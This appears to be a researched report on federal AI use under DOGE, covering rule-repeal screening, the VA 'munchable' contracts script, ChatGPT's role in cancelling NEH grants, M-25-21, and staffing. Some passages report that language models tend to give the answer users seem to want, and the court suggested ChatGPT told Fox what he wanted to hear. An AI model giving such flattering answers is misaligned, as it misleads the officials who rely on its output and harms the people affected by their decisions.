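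Courts require an agency that drops a rule to address the reasons for having it. In 1981 the Reagan administration revoked a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

Congress often allows an agency to regulate without obliging it to, so a rule marked "NO" in the "Statutorily Required" column may still be lawful and useful. The agency may repeal such a rule, but it needs a better reason than the lack of a statutory requirement. If the agency instead argues that the statute forbids the rule, *Loper Bright* weakens its case, because the decision requires courts to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading.

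Public comments create another risk. HUD's slides invited staff to select the arguments "you believe should be in the Final Rule", but an agency must answer all the significant ones, including those it dislikes. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, warns in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that a court may strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond to comments. A court could therefore strike down a repeal because a summary left out one good objection among 100,000 form letters.

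The administration has tried to shorten the process. In April 2025 Trump directed agencies to skip notice and comment when repealing plainly unlawful regulations, if the act's "good cause" exception allowed it. SweetREX prompted reviewers to recommend one of three routes for each section, including the direct final rule and an interim final rule, which takes effect first and collects comments afterwards. In a memo titled *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to presume that deregulation does not trigger several other duties, such as consulting states and tribes or analyzing effects on private property. These steps can save months, but a memo cannot amend a statute, and courts decide whether a claim of good cause is valid.

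Trump has also tried to bypass the process altogether, using an executive order to end a limit on the water flow of showerheads. Nicholas Bagley, a professor of administrative law at the University of Michigan, told the Post that such moves generally "don't stick". He said companies hesitate to rely on an unlawful repeal. A court may restore the rule after they have stopped complying with it.

### What became of the 50 percent target

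DOGE fell far short of its target of repealing 100,000 sections by 20 January 2026. The cuts that agencies announced in 2025 were far smaller. The Transportation Department claimed in May to have deleted 52 regulations, and the Labor Department announced plans in July to remove more than 60. These regulations vary in length, so the counts can't be converted exactly into a share of DOGE's 200,000 sections, but no plausible conversion brings them near half.

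Deregulation was going slowly. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, found that repealing one rule, on reporting who owns a company, accounted for nearly all of the administration's cost reductions through July 2025. Without that repeal, regulatory costs would have risen by $1.1 billion. The forum's president, Doug Holtz-Eakin, told the Post that the administration was "way behind" its own pace in 2017. One person involved in the effort blamed a shortage of staff to write the repeal notices, partly caused by DOGE's layoffs.

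The tool was late. In August 2025, when agencies were supposed to be finishing their lists, the White House budget office presented it to other parts of government on a video call. Staff from the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department joined, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government Regulation*. The tool was still in development then, Elizabeth Skerry of the advocacy group Public Citizen notes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*.

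No published evidence connects a completed repeal to SweetREX. A person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that neither those records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses omits the tool, and HUD's press office did not answer FedScoop's questions. Some repeals may have begun as rows in the spreadsheet. If so, lawyers and OIRA handled them afterwards, and the public cannot tell which ones they were.

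HUD's proposed repeal of its "disparate impact" rule shows how long the ordinary process takes, although nothing links it to the tool. The rule lets people challenge housing practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. HUD sent a draft to the White House budget office in August 2025 and later proposed removing the rule, with comments due by 13 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*. The proposal would remove one short subpart and one sentence elsewhere. It drew 1,109 comments, and the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) found that HUD had published only 607 of them by May. That was more than nine months after the first draft went to the White House, and HUD had not shown that it had answered the comments.

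No documented case of repealing federal rules meets the definition of delegation to AI. The screening at HUD came closer. If reviewers accepted most rows without opening the statute, the model was in effect deciding which rules the department would consider repealing. This matters because staff have limited time, and a rule that never reaches the list is fairly safe from repeal. The completed spreadsheets would at least show how often staff chose DISAGREE.

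### Drafting at the Transportation Department

The idea of writing rules with AI outlasted DOGE. In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees, including senior lawyers, watched a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini, Google's language model. ProPublica, citing internal records and interviews with six staff members, reported in January 2026 that the department planned to use Gemini to write regulations.

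Drafting rules with Gemini at the Transportation Department goes further than SweetREX in one respect. A repeal mostly removes text, while the department's rules set out what airlines, railroads and pipeline operators must do to prevent deaths. The presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. He typed in a topic suggested by someone in the audience, and the model produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the federal code. According to three people who were there, the presenter was not much worried about hallucinations because he expected staff to catch them.

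At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the goal was to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for a first draft. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to notes of the meeting, adding that the department did not even need a very good rule.

Some of his staff objected that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to injuries and deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to putting a high school intern in charge of rulemaking. The department has also lost many of the people who would check the drafts. Its workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000 since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

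It is unclear how much of this has happened. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rule-writing across the government, but four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no such plan elsewhere. Two of them doubted the claim, and one thought it was mainly marketing. Other agencies have been building related tools with less publicity. Ascher notes that the Treasury Department has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents, and that several agencies are working on software to sort comments.

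### Speed, consistency and the cost of checking

The administration's best argument for using AI is that it saves time. James Burnham, DOGE's former chief attorney, told the Post that a president has a limited term and that AI is a logical way to get more of his program done. Voters elected Trump on a promise to cut regulation, and a process that takes years for each rule favors existing rules. The delays also obstruct presidents who want to strengthen protections. Ascher, a critic of this administration, expects the next one to want the same tools because it will have much to do and fewer people to do it.

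The economic benefit of faster repeal depends on which rules are repealed. The White House estimated in 2026 that reversing a group of Biden-era rules would add 0.29 percentage points to annual growth for 20 years. According to a footnote, the estimate assumes that the rules have no market benefits, an assumption "surely violated in practice", but it also leaves out productivity gains. Skerry makes the opposite point, that regulations save lives. A tool that speeds up repeal is valuable only if it can distinguish useless rules from useful ones, or leaves people enough time to do so.

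AI can clearly help find some useless regulations. The federal health department used it in 2020 to look for archaic language and defunct provisions in its rules. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a more recent tool, built by Stanford researchers to search 500 million words of state statutes for obsolete material such as stale reporting requirements. A clerk can confirm in a few minutes that a report goes to an office that no longer exists. Few people would miss such provisions, but they are unlikely to make up half of the federal code.

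Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. Applying the same criteria to every section may be fairer than letting each office judge its own rules, since officials have an interest in defending what they wrote. But a language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same section can get a YES on one run and a NO on the next. Ascher recommends asking more than once and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning. He also points out that models tend to give the answer users seem to want. A prompt built around reasons to delete may therefore produce answers that consistently lean toward deletion, and repeating the question would not reveal this bias.

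His most useful test is whether checking an output takes less work than producing it. A lawyer can readily check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but not its claim that the rule fits all relevant precedents. The same difference applies to SweetREX, where the question was whether any provision required a given section. If the model answers YES and cites a provision, the reviewer can look it up. Checking a NO means confirming that no such provision exists anywhere, which may require redoing the research. NO answers led to deletion, so the tool saved labor least reliably in the cases where an error would remove a rule.

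Ascher concludes that an agency should generate only as much text as people can properly review, and that plans to automate nearly all of a rulemaking task deserve "extreme skepticism". He allows that testing could change this conclusion for comments. An agency could run the software on the comments from an old rulemaking and compare the result with what its staff found at the time. HUD's slides report the hours saved to a tenth of an hour but give no error rate.

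## Human review in practice: contracts and grants screened by DOGE

DOGE's screening of contracts and grants took effect much faster than its screening of rules, because an agency can end a contract or grant with a letter but needs months to repeal a regulation. The contract and grant screening is also better documented. Reporters obtained the script that DOGE ran at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and lawyers took sworn testimony from the two men who canceled grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH).

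Both screenings followed from Executive Order 14222, which Trump issued on 26 February 2025. It gave agency heads 30 days, until 28 March, to review their contracts and grants in consultation with their DOGE team leads, and to cancel or change them where appropriate. The order left the decision with the agency head.

### How the veterans' contracts script worked

Sahil Lavingia, the DOGE engineer who wrote the script, joined the department on 17 March, 11 days before the deadline. He had run a small e-commerce company and had no background in health care or government. ProPublica (2025) reported that he finished a first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code, and spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them. He told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, though the department puts the number of contracts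 at 76,000.

The script ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract number and total value, then to decide whether the contract was "munchable". Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, a few pages that mostly contain summary information. ProPublica noted in its analysis of the prompts that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract.

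The model's verdict on a contract depended mainly on how far the work was from the patient. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes the levels. Level 0 was "direct patient care", such as bedside nursing, which the model was supposed to spare. Level 1 included consultants whose work the department could not bring in-house. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and those related to DEI were munchable.

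Lavingia's prompt left most of the important terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits" work, "necessary consultant" and DEI. It asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable but gave it no prices for comparison. It also listed tasks that the department's staff could supposedly take over easily, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason, although the department had a hiring freeze. A newer model reading the whole contract would avoid many of the script's mistakes, but somebody would still have to tell it whether a hospital had a technician to spare, because that information isn't in the contract.

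The instruction about patient care led the model to flag several contracts for internet service, because connectivity was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care and the department could probably provide it in-house. The model also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices, but the first pass had returned "not found" for every field, so the model had almost no information about it. Its stated reason was that "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", the contract was munchable. The script could therefore treat missing information as a reason to cancel. None of these contracts is among the canceled ones that ProPublica names.

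The invented contract values were easier to catch than the mistake about the ceiling lifts, which a reviewer could find only by opening the contract. The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked up an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were already in public databases, and anyone who sorted the list by value could have noticed the same figure more than a thousand times. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

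DOGE staff adjusted the prompt after seeing its results. ProPublica found that every clarification related to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one of these clarifications probably came from a colleague who had complained that the script was not aggressive enough. If people correct a tool only for the contracts it misses, it will tend to flag more and more contracts wrongly.

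The documents from ProPublica's source included results from the first attempts to run the code, so later versions may have made fewer mistakes. Lavingia said that he would never recommend running his code and following its output.

### Who reviewed the veterans' contracts

Lavingia said in his defense that the department terminated nothing "without human review". He said he gave VA employees a list of contracts with the munchable ones at the top and left the decisions to them. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by the career staff responsible for each contract, contracting officials and senior leaders, according to ProPublica's follow-up report. He also said the department would cancel work it could not do itself only if it had a contingency plan.

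Many employees told ProPublica that they could not tell who made the final decisions. Some described very short deadlines, and one recalled having a few hours to justify keeping a contract. An internal email told staff that a contract was on a list for possible termination, asked for a one-sentence justification of no more than 255 characters, and said that anyone who objected should "go up your chain".

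However, the accounts of short deadlines and the 255-character limit date from before Lavingia arrived, so they are evidence of how the department handled DOGE's earlier lists. It may or may not have handled his the same way. The complaint about not knowing who decided doesn't contradict Lavingia either, because someone could have reviewed every contract without telling the people who worked with it. But not knowing who decided makes his claim impossible to check. The department has not published the reviewers' notes, or said how long they had for each contract or whether they read past the first few pages.

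It is not known how many of the more than 2,000 contracts the model flagged were later canceled. In June 2025 the VA said it had canceled nearly 600 contracts overall, while Democratic members of the Senate veterans' committee counted 655. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts were among those canceled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research and another for analyzing blood samples for a VA research project.

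The confirmed overlap of two dozen contracts is weak evidence that the script influenced officials' choices. If they had picked 600 of the department's 76,000 contracts without looking at the script's list, about 16 would have been on it by chance. But two dozen is a minimum, and the real number could be far higher, because reporters had to check contracts one at a time.

Even if every cancellation had come from the script's list, about two-thirds of the flagged contracts would still have been in force in June 2025. The true share was probably higher, because DOGE had been choosing contracts to cancel before the script existed. Officials had therefore not canceled everything on the list by then, although some of the remaining contracts may still have been awaiting cancellation.

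On the five questions for judging delegation, the script was used on real contracts, and only department officials could end one. It is unclear whether a flagged contract survived if nobody defended it, whether reviewers had the time, information and power to defend it, or how often they rejected the script's flags. The evidence suggests that the script influenced which contracts officials examined, but it doesn't establish that the model's output decided whether any of them ended.

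Congress has tried to find out more. At a forum in June 2025, lawmakers said the department had sent them incomplete and inaccurate lists of canceled contracts, which they called "gobbledygook". Senator Angus King, an independent, said the simplest thing would be to send a list.

### How DOGE canceled the humanities grants

Unlike the VA case, the NEH case has evidence on how decisions were made. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the grantees' lawsuits, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

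The endowment's own staff did the first sorting, rating grants awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". Justin Fox of DOGE meanwhile searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Neither Fox nor his colleague Nathan Cavanaugh had worked in government or grant administration before joining DOGE. They first met the endowment's leaders on 12 March 2025, and that day Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent.

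Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that the endowment's staff had rated "not applicable". He testified that he was looking for more grants "to terminate". For each grant, he submitted the short description from the spreadsheet and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether it related "at all" to DEI. McMahon cites a range of 1,162 spreadsheet rows for these prompts. Fox admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term "DEI".

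The low bar set by "at all" explains some of the results. ChatGPT classified a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs as DEI, along with a project to digitize African American newspapers from California. It also flagged a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the writings would shed light on "Jewish thought". Its answer on a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes is harder to explain. That answer began with "Yes.", summarized the industry's lobbying and ended with "#DEI". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred which answer Fox wanted and given it. Nobody tested this, and beginning with "Yes." may have been enough to produce the weak reason that followed.

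Fox and Cavanaugh then combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and gave McDonald the resulting lists. They did not read the grant applications. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. When he was shown several examples in his deposition, he agreed that they identified nothing to do with DEI.

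McDonald had objected at the time. On 31 March, Fox wrote to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that this was a tactic to hurry him. The next day McDonald asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale clearly showed no DEI component, but added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters and put McDonald's signature on them, and Fox sent them from an address outside the endowment's email system.

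DOGE's "to cancel" lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. The list of grants to keep was mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

### Did ChatGPT decide which grants to cancel?

These numbers make it doubtful that ChatGPT's answers determined many of the outcomes. DOGE canceled about 97 percent of the grants, so a different answer from the model would rarely have saved one. DOGE also refused McDonald's emailed plea for grants whose listed rationale gave no reason to cancel them. McDonald said the aim was a "clean slate", and the endowment's other senior official, Adam Wolfson, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were after grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, not only those related to DEI.

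ChatGPT may have had more influence earlier, when Fox was looking for grants to add to the list. According to McMahon, DOGE selected grants using ChatGPT's rationales, keywords, DEI ratings and the fact that the previous administration had made the awards. But the ruling gives no count of how many answers were "Yes." or how often DOGE overrode one. It seems more likely that ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for cancellations that two DOGE employees wanted anyway.

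The five questions have clearer answers here than for the veterans' contracts. DOGE used the system on real grants. The letters were legally acts of the acting chairman, whose signature DOGE had typed. A grant on the list ended unless DOGE relented. McDonald was the only official outside DOGE in a position to review the whole list. He lacked the information to assess the rationales and the power to reject them, and his objections changed nothing.

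A low rejection rate alone would not have proved this. Wolfson testified that in the endowment's ordinary process, chairs accepted the advisory council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time. By then, though, outside experts, staff and the council had considered the application. McDonald's review in 2025 failed because no one had done that work before it reached him, and nobody later in the process would listen to him.

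Effective authority at the endowment moved mainly from its chairman to Fox and Cavanaugh, so the case is a poor example of delegation to AI. It does show how an AI output can make other people's decision look like the result of an assessment.

### What the court held

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because DOGE had targeted grants for the views it associated with them. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Finally, DOGE had acted without legal authority, because Congress gave the power to make grants to the endowment's chair, acting with the advice of its council, and not to DOGE. A president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but not to create new ones.

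To reach the last conclusion, McMahon had to decide who had made the choice. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision. In a separate case before the Supreme Court, it had described DOGE as an advisory body that only made recommendations. Early in the grant lawsuits, when little evidence was available, McMahon herself had thought the claim about DOGE's authority was unlikely to succeed.

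McMahon changed her mind after seeing the documents. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after she ordered it to supply the rest. Until then, the official file gave no sign that AI had been involved, so an agency's records not mentioning AI is weak evidence that nobody used it.

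The government also argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. She compared the argument to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). Her three holdings make an agency answerable for what it does with AI output, but don't forbid it to use AI. That is a sensible rule, since Fox chose the question and acted on the answers.

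McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to withdraw the letters, but she did not order immediate payment. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the government may not redirect the more than $100 million involved. It was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal. To get the money, grantees may have to bring a second case in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the government. By the time of the ruling, many of them had lost more than a year. Some had taken unpaid leave from teaching because their grants required them to work full time on the funded project.

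### The federal rules for high-impact AI

The White House budget office has rules for uses of AI like these. Its memorandum of 3 April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets out what agencies must do before relying on AI for important decisions. It calls a use "high-impact" when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil liberties, health and safety, and access to government programs and services.

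The definition of high-impact AI covers more than delegated decisions, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision without settling it. A use can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having an official sign off. But AI used in an important process isn't high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. An agency that wants to avoid the rules will therefore argue that its officials had other reasons for the decision.

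For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires seven practices:

- testing before use, in a way that reflects real conditions
- a written impact assessment, with a review by someone who did not help develop the system and a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- continued monitoring of performance and harm
- training for the people who operate the system
- suitable human oversight and accountability
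- timely human review and a chance to appeal for those affected, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can exempt a small, temporary pilot, or waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

Neither screening technically broke M-25-21's rules when it took place. Lavingia wrote his script two weeks before the memorandum appeared. Fox had already chosen the grants, and on the day it appeared he reported sending 1,208 termination notices to organizations. The compliance deadline was 3 April 2026. However, an earlier Office of Management and Budget memorandum was still in force in March 2025. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*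 set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety until M-25-21 replaced it.

The NEH screening would have fallen well short of the newer standard. Fox could hardly have tested whether ChatGPT applied the right idea of DEI, because he had not settled on one. McDonald could not have signed off on the risk of a system he didn't know about. The termination letters claimed that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notification process and offered an email address for "urgent questions" instead of an appeal. The government's best argument would be that ChatGPT was not a principal basis for the cancellations, because DOGE would have canceled most of the grants regardless. That may well be true, but making the argument would mean admitting that the stated rationales were not the real reasons.

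Whether the screening of veterans' contracts was a high-impact use depends on how officials used the list. Maintenance of patient lifts affects health and safety, and losing a contract has a material effect on the firm, so the use was high-impact if the model's label was a main reason for ending such a contract. If officials reviewed each contract afresh, the requirements would not apply. The script's author built it on his second day and used it that same week, which left little time for testing, and the department has published no impact assessment for it. The department declined to say whether it would keep using the tool, so it is also unknown whether the 2026 deadline ever mattered for it.

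The memorandum does little to help outsiders find out. It creates no rights for the public, so a contractor cannot sue an agency for skipping an assessment. For most uses, the agency decides whether an output was a principal basis for a decision. The NEH grantees won under the Constitution and the endowment's own statute.

### Does screening only set the order of work?

Lavingia described his list as having the "munchable" contracts at the top, which suggests a more general defense of screening. Officials have to start somewhere, and if software puts the most doubtful contracts first and people then judge each one properly, the software has only set the order of their work, as a triage nurse does for a doctor.

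This defense is sound if people read the whole list, because a contract's position then affects only when they read it. It is weaker if they stop partway. At an hour per contract, 50 people working 40-hour weeks would need one week to read the 2,000 flagged contracts and 38 weeks to read all 76,000. A team with 11 days left would almost certainly concentrate on the top of the list, and contracts further down would avoid cancellation because nobody had read them.

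In that situation, the model can have a large influence even if reviewers are strict. Suppose they read only the 2,000 flagged contracts and cancel 500. Rejecting three-quarters of the model's flags looks like vigorous oversight, but every canceled contract is still one that the model flagged. The nurse's sorting is safer partly because a patient at the back of the line still sees the doctor.

The department could reply that it did not need to stop partway. It employs nearly 500,000 people, and those who manage a contract already know what it is for. An hour per contract is not an impossible amount of work when divided among them. In June 2025, well after the 30 days had passed, Kasperowicz said the department was reviewing all 76,000 contracts. If it did review them all, and the staff responsible could save a contract by explaining its purpose, this defense is largely sound.

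The list labeled each contract "munchable" or not and gave a reason, so reviewers saw a verdict before they began. A plain ranking would have set the same order of work without suggesting a conclusion. The department could also have tested the script by hiding the labels and mixing some unflagged contracts into the pile. Similar cancellation rates for flagged and unflagged contracts would have shown that the script was not finding waste, while a much higher rate for the flagged ones would have meant that it probably was.

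The defense does not fit the NEH case, because DOGE's lists there were not meant for someone else to review. Fox and Cavanaugh relied on the short descriptions, nobody checked the applications, and the two refused McDonald's request to reconsider some of the grants.

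## AI and staffing decisions in the US government

DOGE also wanted fewer federal employees, and the civilian workforce shrank by 10.3 percent in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026). People have variously claimed that AI chose whom to dismiss, that it replaced those who left, and that the administration cited it to justify cuts it wanted for other reasons. The evidence for all three claims is weak. The staff losses may still have given AI more influence over some decisions, because an agency with fewer people has less time to check its software's output.

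### How people left

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 large agencies from January 2025 to early January 2026. About 378,000 people left these agencies and 127,000 joined.

| How they left | Number | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resignation or retirement | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other terminations, including expired temporary jobs | 39,848 | 10.5% |
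| Early retirement during a layoff or reorganization | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during a probationary or trial period | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Formal layoff | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Other, including transfers and deaths | 13,487 | 3.6% |

In January 2025, the government emailed civilian staff an offer of deferred resignation under the subject line "Fork in the Road". Most people who accepted it went on paid leave and left their jobs by 30 September. Probationary employees, usually in their first year or two in a job, have fewer legal protections than other staff. A formal layoff, or "reduction in force", eliminates the position itself.

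Other counts of layoffs are higher. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* puts them at 10,436, partly because it includes the foreign aid agency USAID, which gave GAO no data. In December 2025, Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), counted 17,000 layoffs among 317,000 departures, according to Bloomberg News' *Federal workforce’s toll after a year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). Even by that count, layoffs were only about 5 percent of departures. OPM's *Workforce Changes* shows a net loss of 258,108 employees between Trump's inauguration and September 2026, with some defense data missing.

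FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number* reports that Kupor described 92 percent of the departures as voluntary. Many of these people left under pressure. The resignation offer email said the administration could not give "full assurance" that their positions would survive, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade*. But nobody selected them individually, so AI could have chosen who left only in the terminations, probationary dismissals and layoffs, which made up about 14 percent of the departures GAO counted.

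### Did AI choose whom to dismiss?

On Saturday 22 February 2025, OPM emailed staff across the executive branch under the subject line "What did you do last week?" and asked for about five bullet points by the end of Monday. Musk had posted on X that failure to respond would count as a resignation, though the email contained no such threat. On Monday, three people with knowledge of the system told NBC News that the replies would go into a language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". They said this was why the email asked staff not to send links or attachments (NBC Bay Area, *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*).

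Musk denied it the same day, writing "No LLM [large language model] needed here" and calling the email "basically a check to see if the employee had a pulse" (Baio, *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses*). Also that day, OPM's acting director sent agencies a memo telling them to review the replies themselves and leaving any action to their leaders (Ezell, 2025, *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?*). The memo does not mention AI.

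Musk had an obvious reason to deny the story, so his denial doesn't settle the matter. But NBC's sources described a plan, which later accounts presented as something that had happened. For instance, *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*, from Rep. Beyer's office, says that DOGE's team "reportedly used AI systems to analyze" the emails. Neither the letter nor the NBC report identifies anyone who lost a job because of a model's output.

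The replies would also have been a poor basis for such verdicts. The FBI, the State Department and the Defense Department told their staff not to respond, and by Monday OPM had told agencies that replying was voluntary. FedScoop found that OPM later removed the words "explicitly voluntary" from its privacy assessment and wrote that the consequences of not replying would vary from email to email. Five bullet points about one week are also weak evidence of whether the government needs a job done.

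OPM ended the exercise in August 2025. Kupor said in CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees* that OPM would no longer "manage the five things process nor utilize it internally", which leaves open how it had used the replies until then. A nonprofit has since sued for the emails and received about 200 replies from OPM staff, according to a Business Insider story copied in SarkariForms' *'Political stunts' and 'efforts to humiliate'* (2026). Only the prompts, logs or internal messages of DOGE's staff could show whether a model read the replies.

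There is better evidence that DOGE used a language model on another set of emails, the replies to the "Fork in the Road" resignation offer. WIRED saw materials showing that DOGE affiliates at OPM had tested and used Meta's Llama 2 to review and classify these replies, according to beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. Employees chose whether to resign, so the model was sorting their decisions, although a misread reply could have caused somebody trouble.

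AutoRIF, the other system that people suspected of choosing whom to dismiss, is a Pentagon program more than 25 years old. It took records from the Pentagon's personnel system, applied layoff rules and listed eligible employees. Under DOGE's direction, OPM developers built a web version called the Workforce Reshaping Tool. It let several people work on a layoff at once and upload employee data instead of typing it in, according to the Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government to Use Software for Rapid Layoffs, 260K Already Gone* (2025).

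Reports that DOGE was rewriting the program led to speculation about firing by algorithm. Straight Arrow News' *DOGE altering 20-year-old DOD software to automate firing of workers* asked whether AI alone would determine the firings, but cited a government employee who said that people still had to confirm all the data by hand. *Seems a Bit DOGE-y*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, says it was unclear whether the modified program involved AI. Reuters later described the finished version in more detail and did not mention AI.

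The program had little need for AI because federal law fixes how employees are ranked for layoffs, using type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. Officials use their discretion earlier, when they choose which offices and positions to eliminate. Automation can still do harm. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Reuters that building bad assumptions into the process would produce errors on a larger scale than any individual could.

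The new version also came too late for many of the layoffs. In early May 2025, OPM was about to start demonstrating it and testing it with users, and personnel staff were still doing most layoffs with spreadsheets. The education and health departments, two of the three that account for nearly all the layoffs in GAO's count, had already sent their main notices in March and April. The May report cannot show whether agencies used the tool later. Even if every formal layoff in GAO's count had gone through it, the tool would have handled fewer than one in fifty departures.

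The best-documented dispute over who chose people for dismissal is about whether officials at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) or at the employees' own agencies made the decision. In September 2025 a federal court in California held that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their probationary employees. The government has appealed.

### Did AI replace the people who left?

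The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, has the best-known chatbot, GSAi. In March 2025 DOGE expanded it from a pilot of about 150 people to around 1,500 while continuing to cut jobs, according to *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). GSA had been developing the tool for 18 months, beginning under President Biden, according to Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE*, although the timing of the expansion made it look like a replacement for the staff who were leaving.

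Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who led GSA's technology arm, suggested that "coding agents" could replace employees across the government and that AI could automate GSA's finance functions. GSA itself lists more modest uses: drafting documents, summarizing meeting notes, writing first-draft code and looking up policy. All of these are assistance as long as the employee reads the result and can tell whether it is right.

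GSAi's successor, USAi, offers similar tools to other agencies. On this shared platform, agencies can compare models from different vendors and track how their staff use them, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). About 25 agencies were using it by June 2026. FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* reports that GSA is adding 16 more agencies, but MeriTalk (2026), covering the same conference talk, reports that it is adding 60 by the end of the year.

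In that talk, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said that 70 percent of the agency's staff regularly used AI, up from 15 percent at the start of the Trump administration. GSA had about 13,400 employees in December 2024 and 8,500 in January 2026, so the number of regular users rose from about 2,000 to about 5,900. The share rose faster than the number because the agency shrank. These figures cover any use of AI at GSA, and the number of agencies on USAi doesn't measure how many people use the platform.

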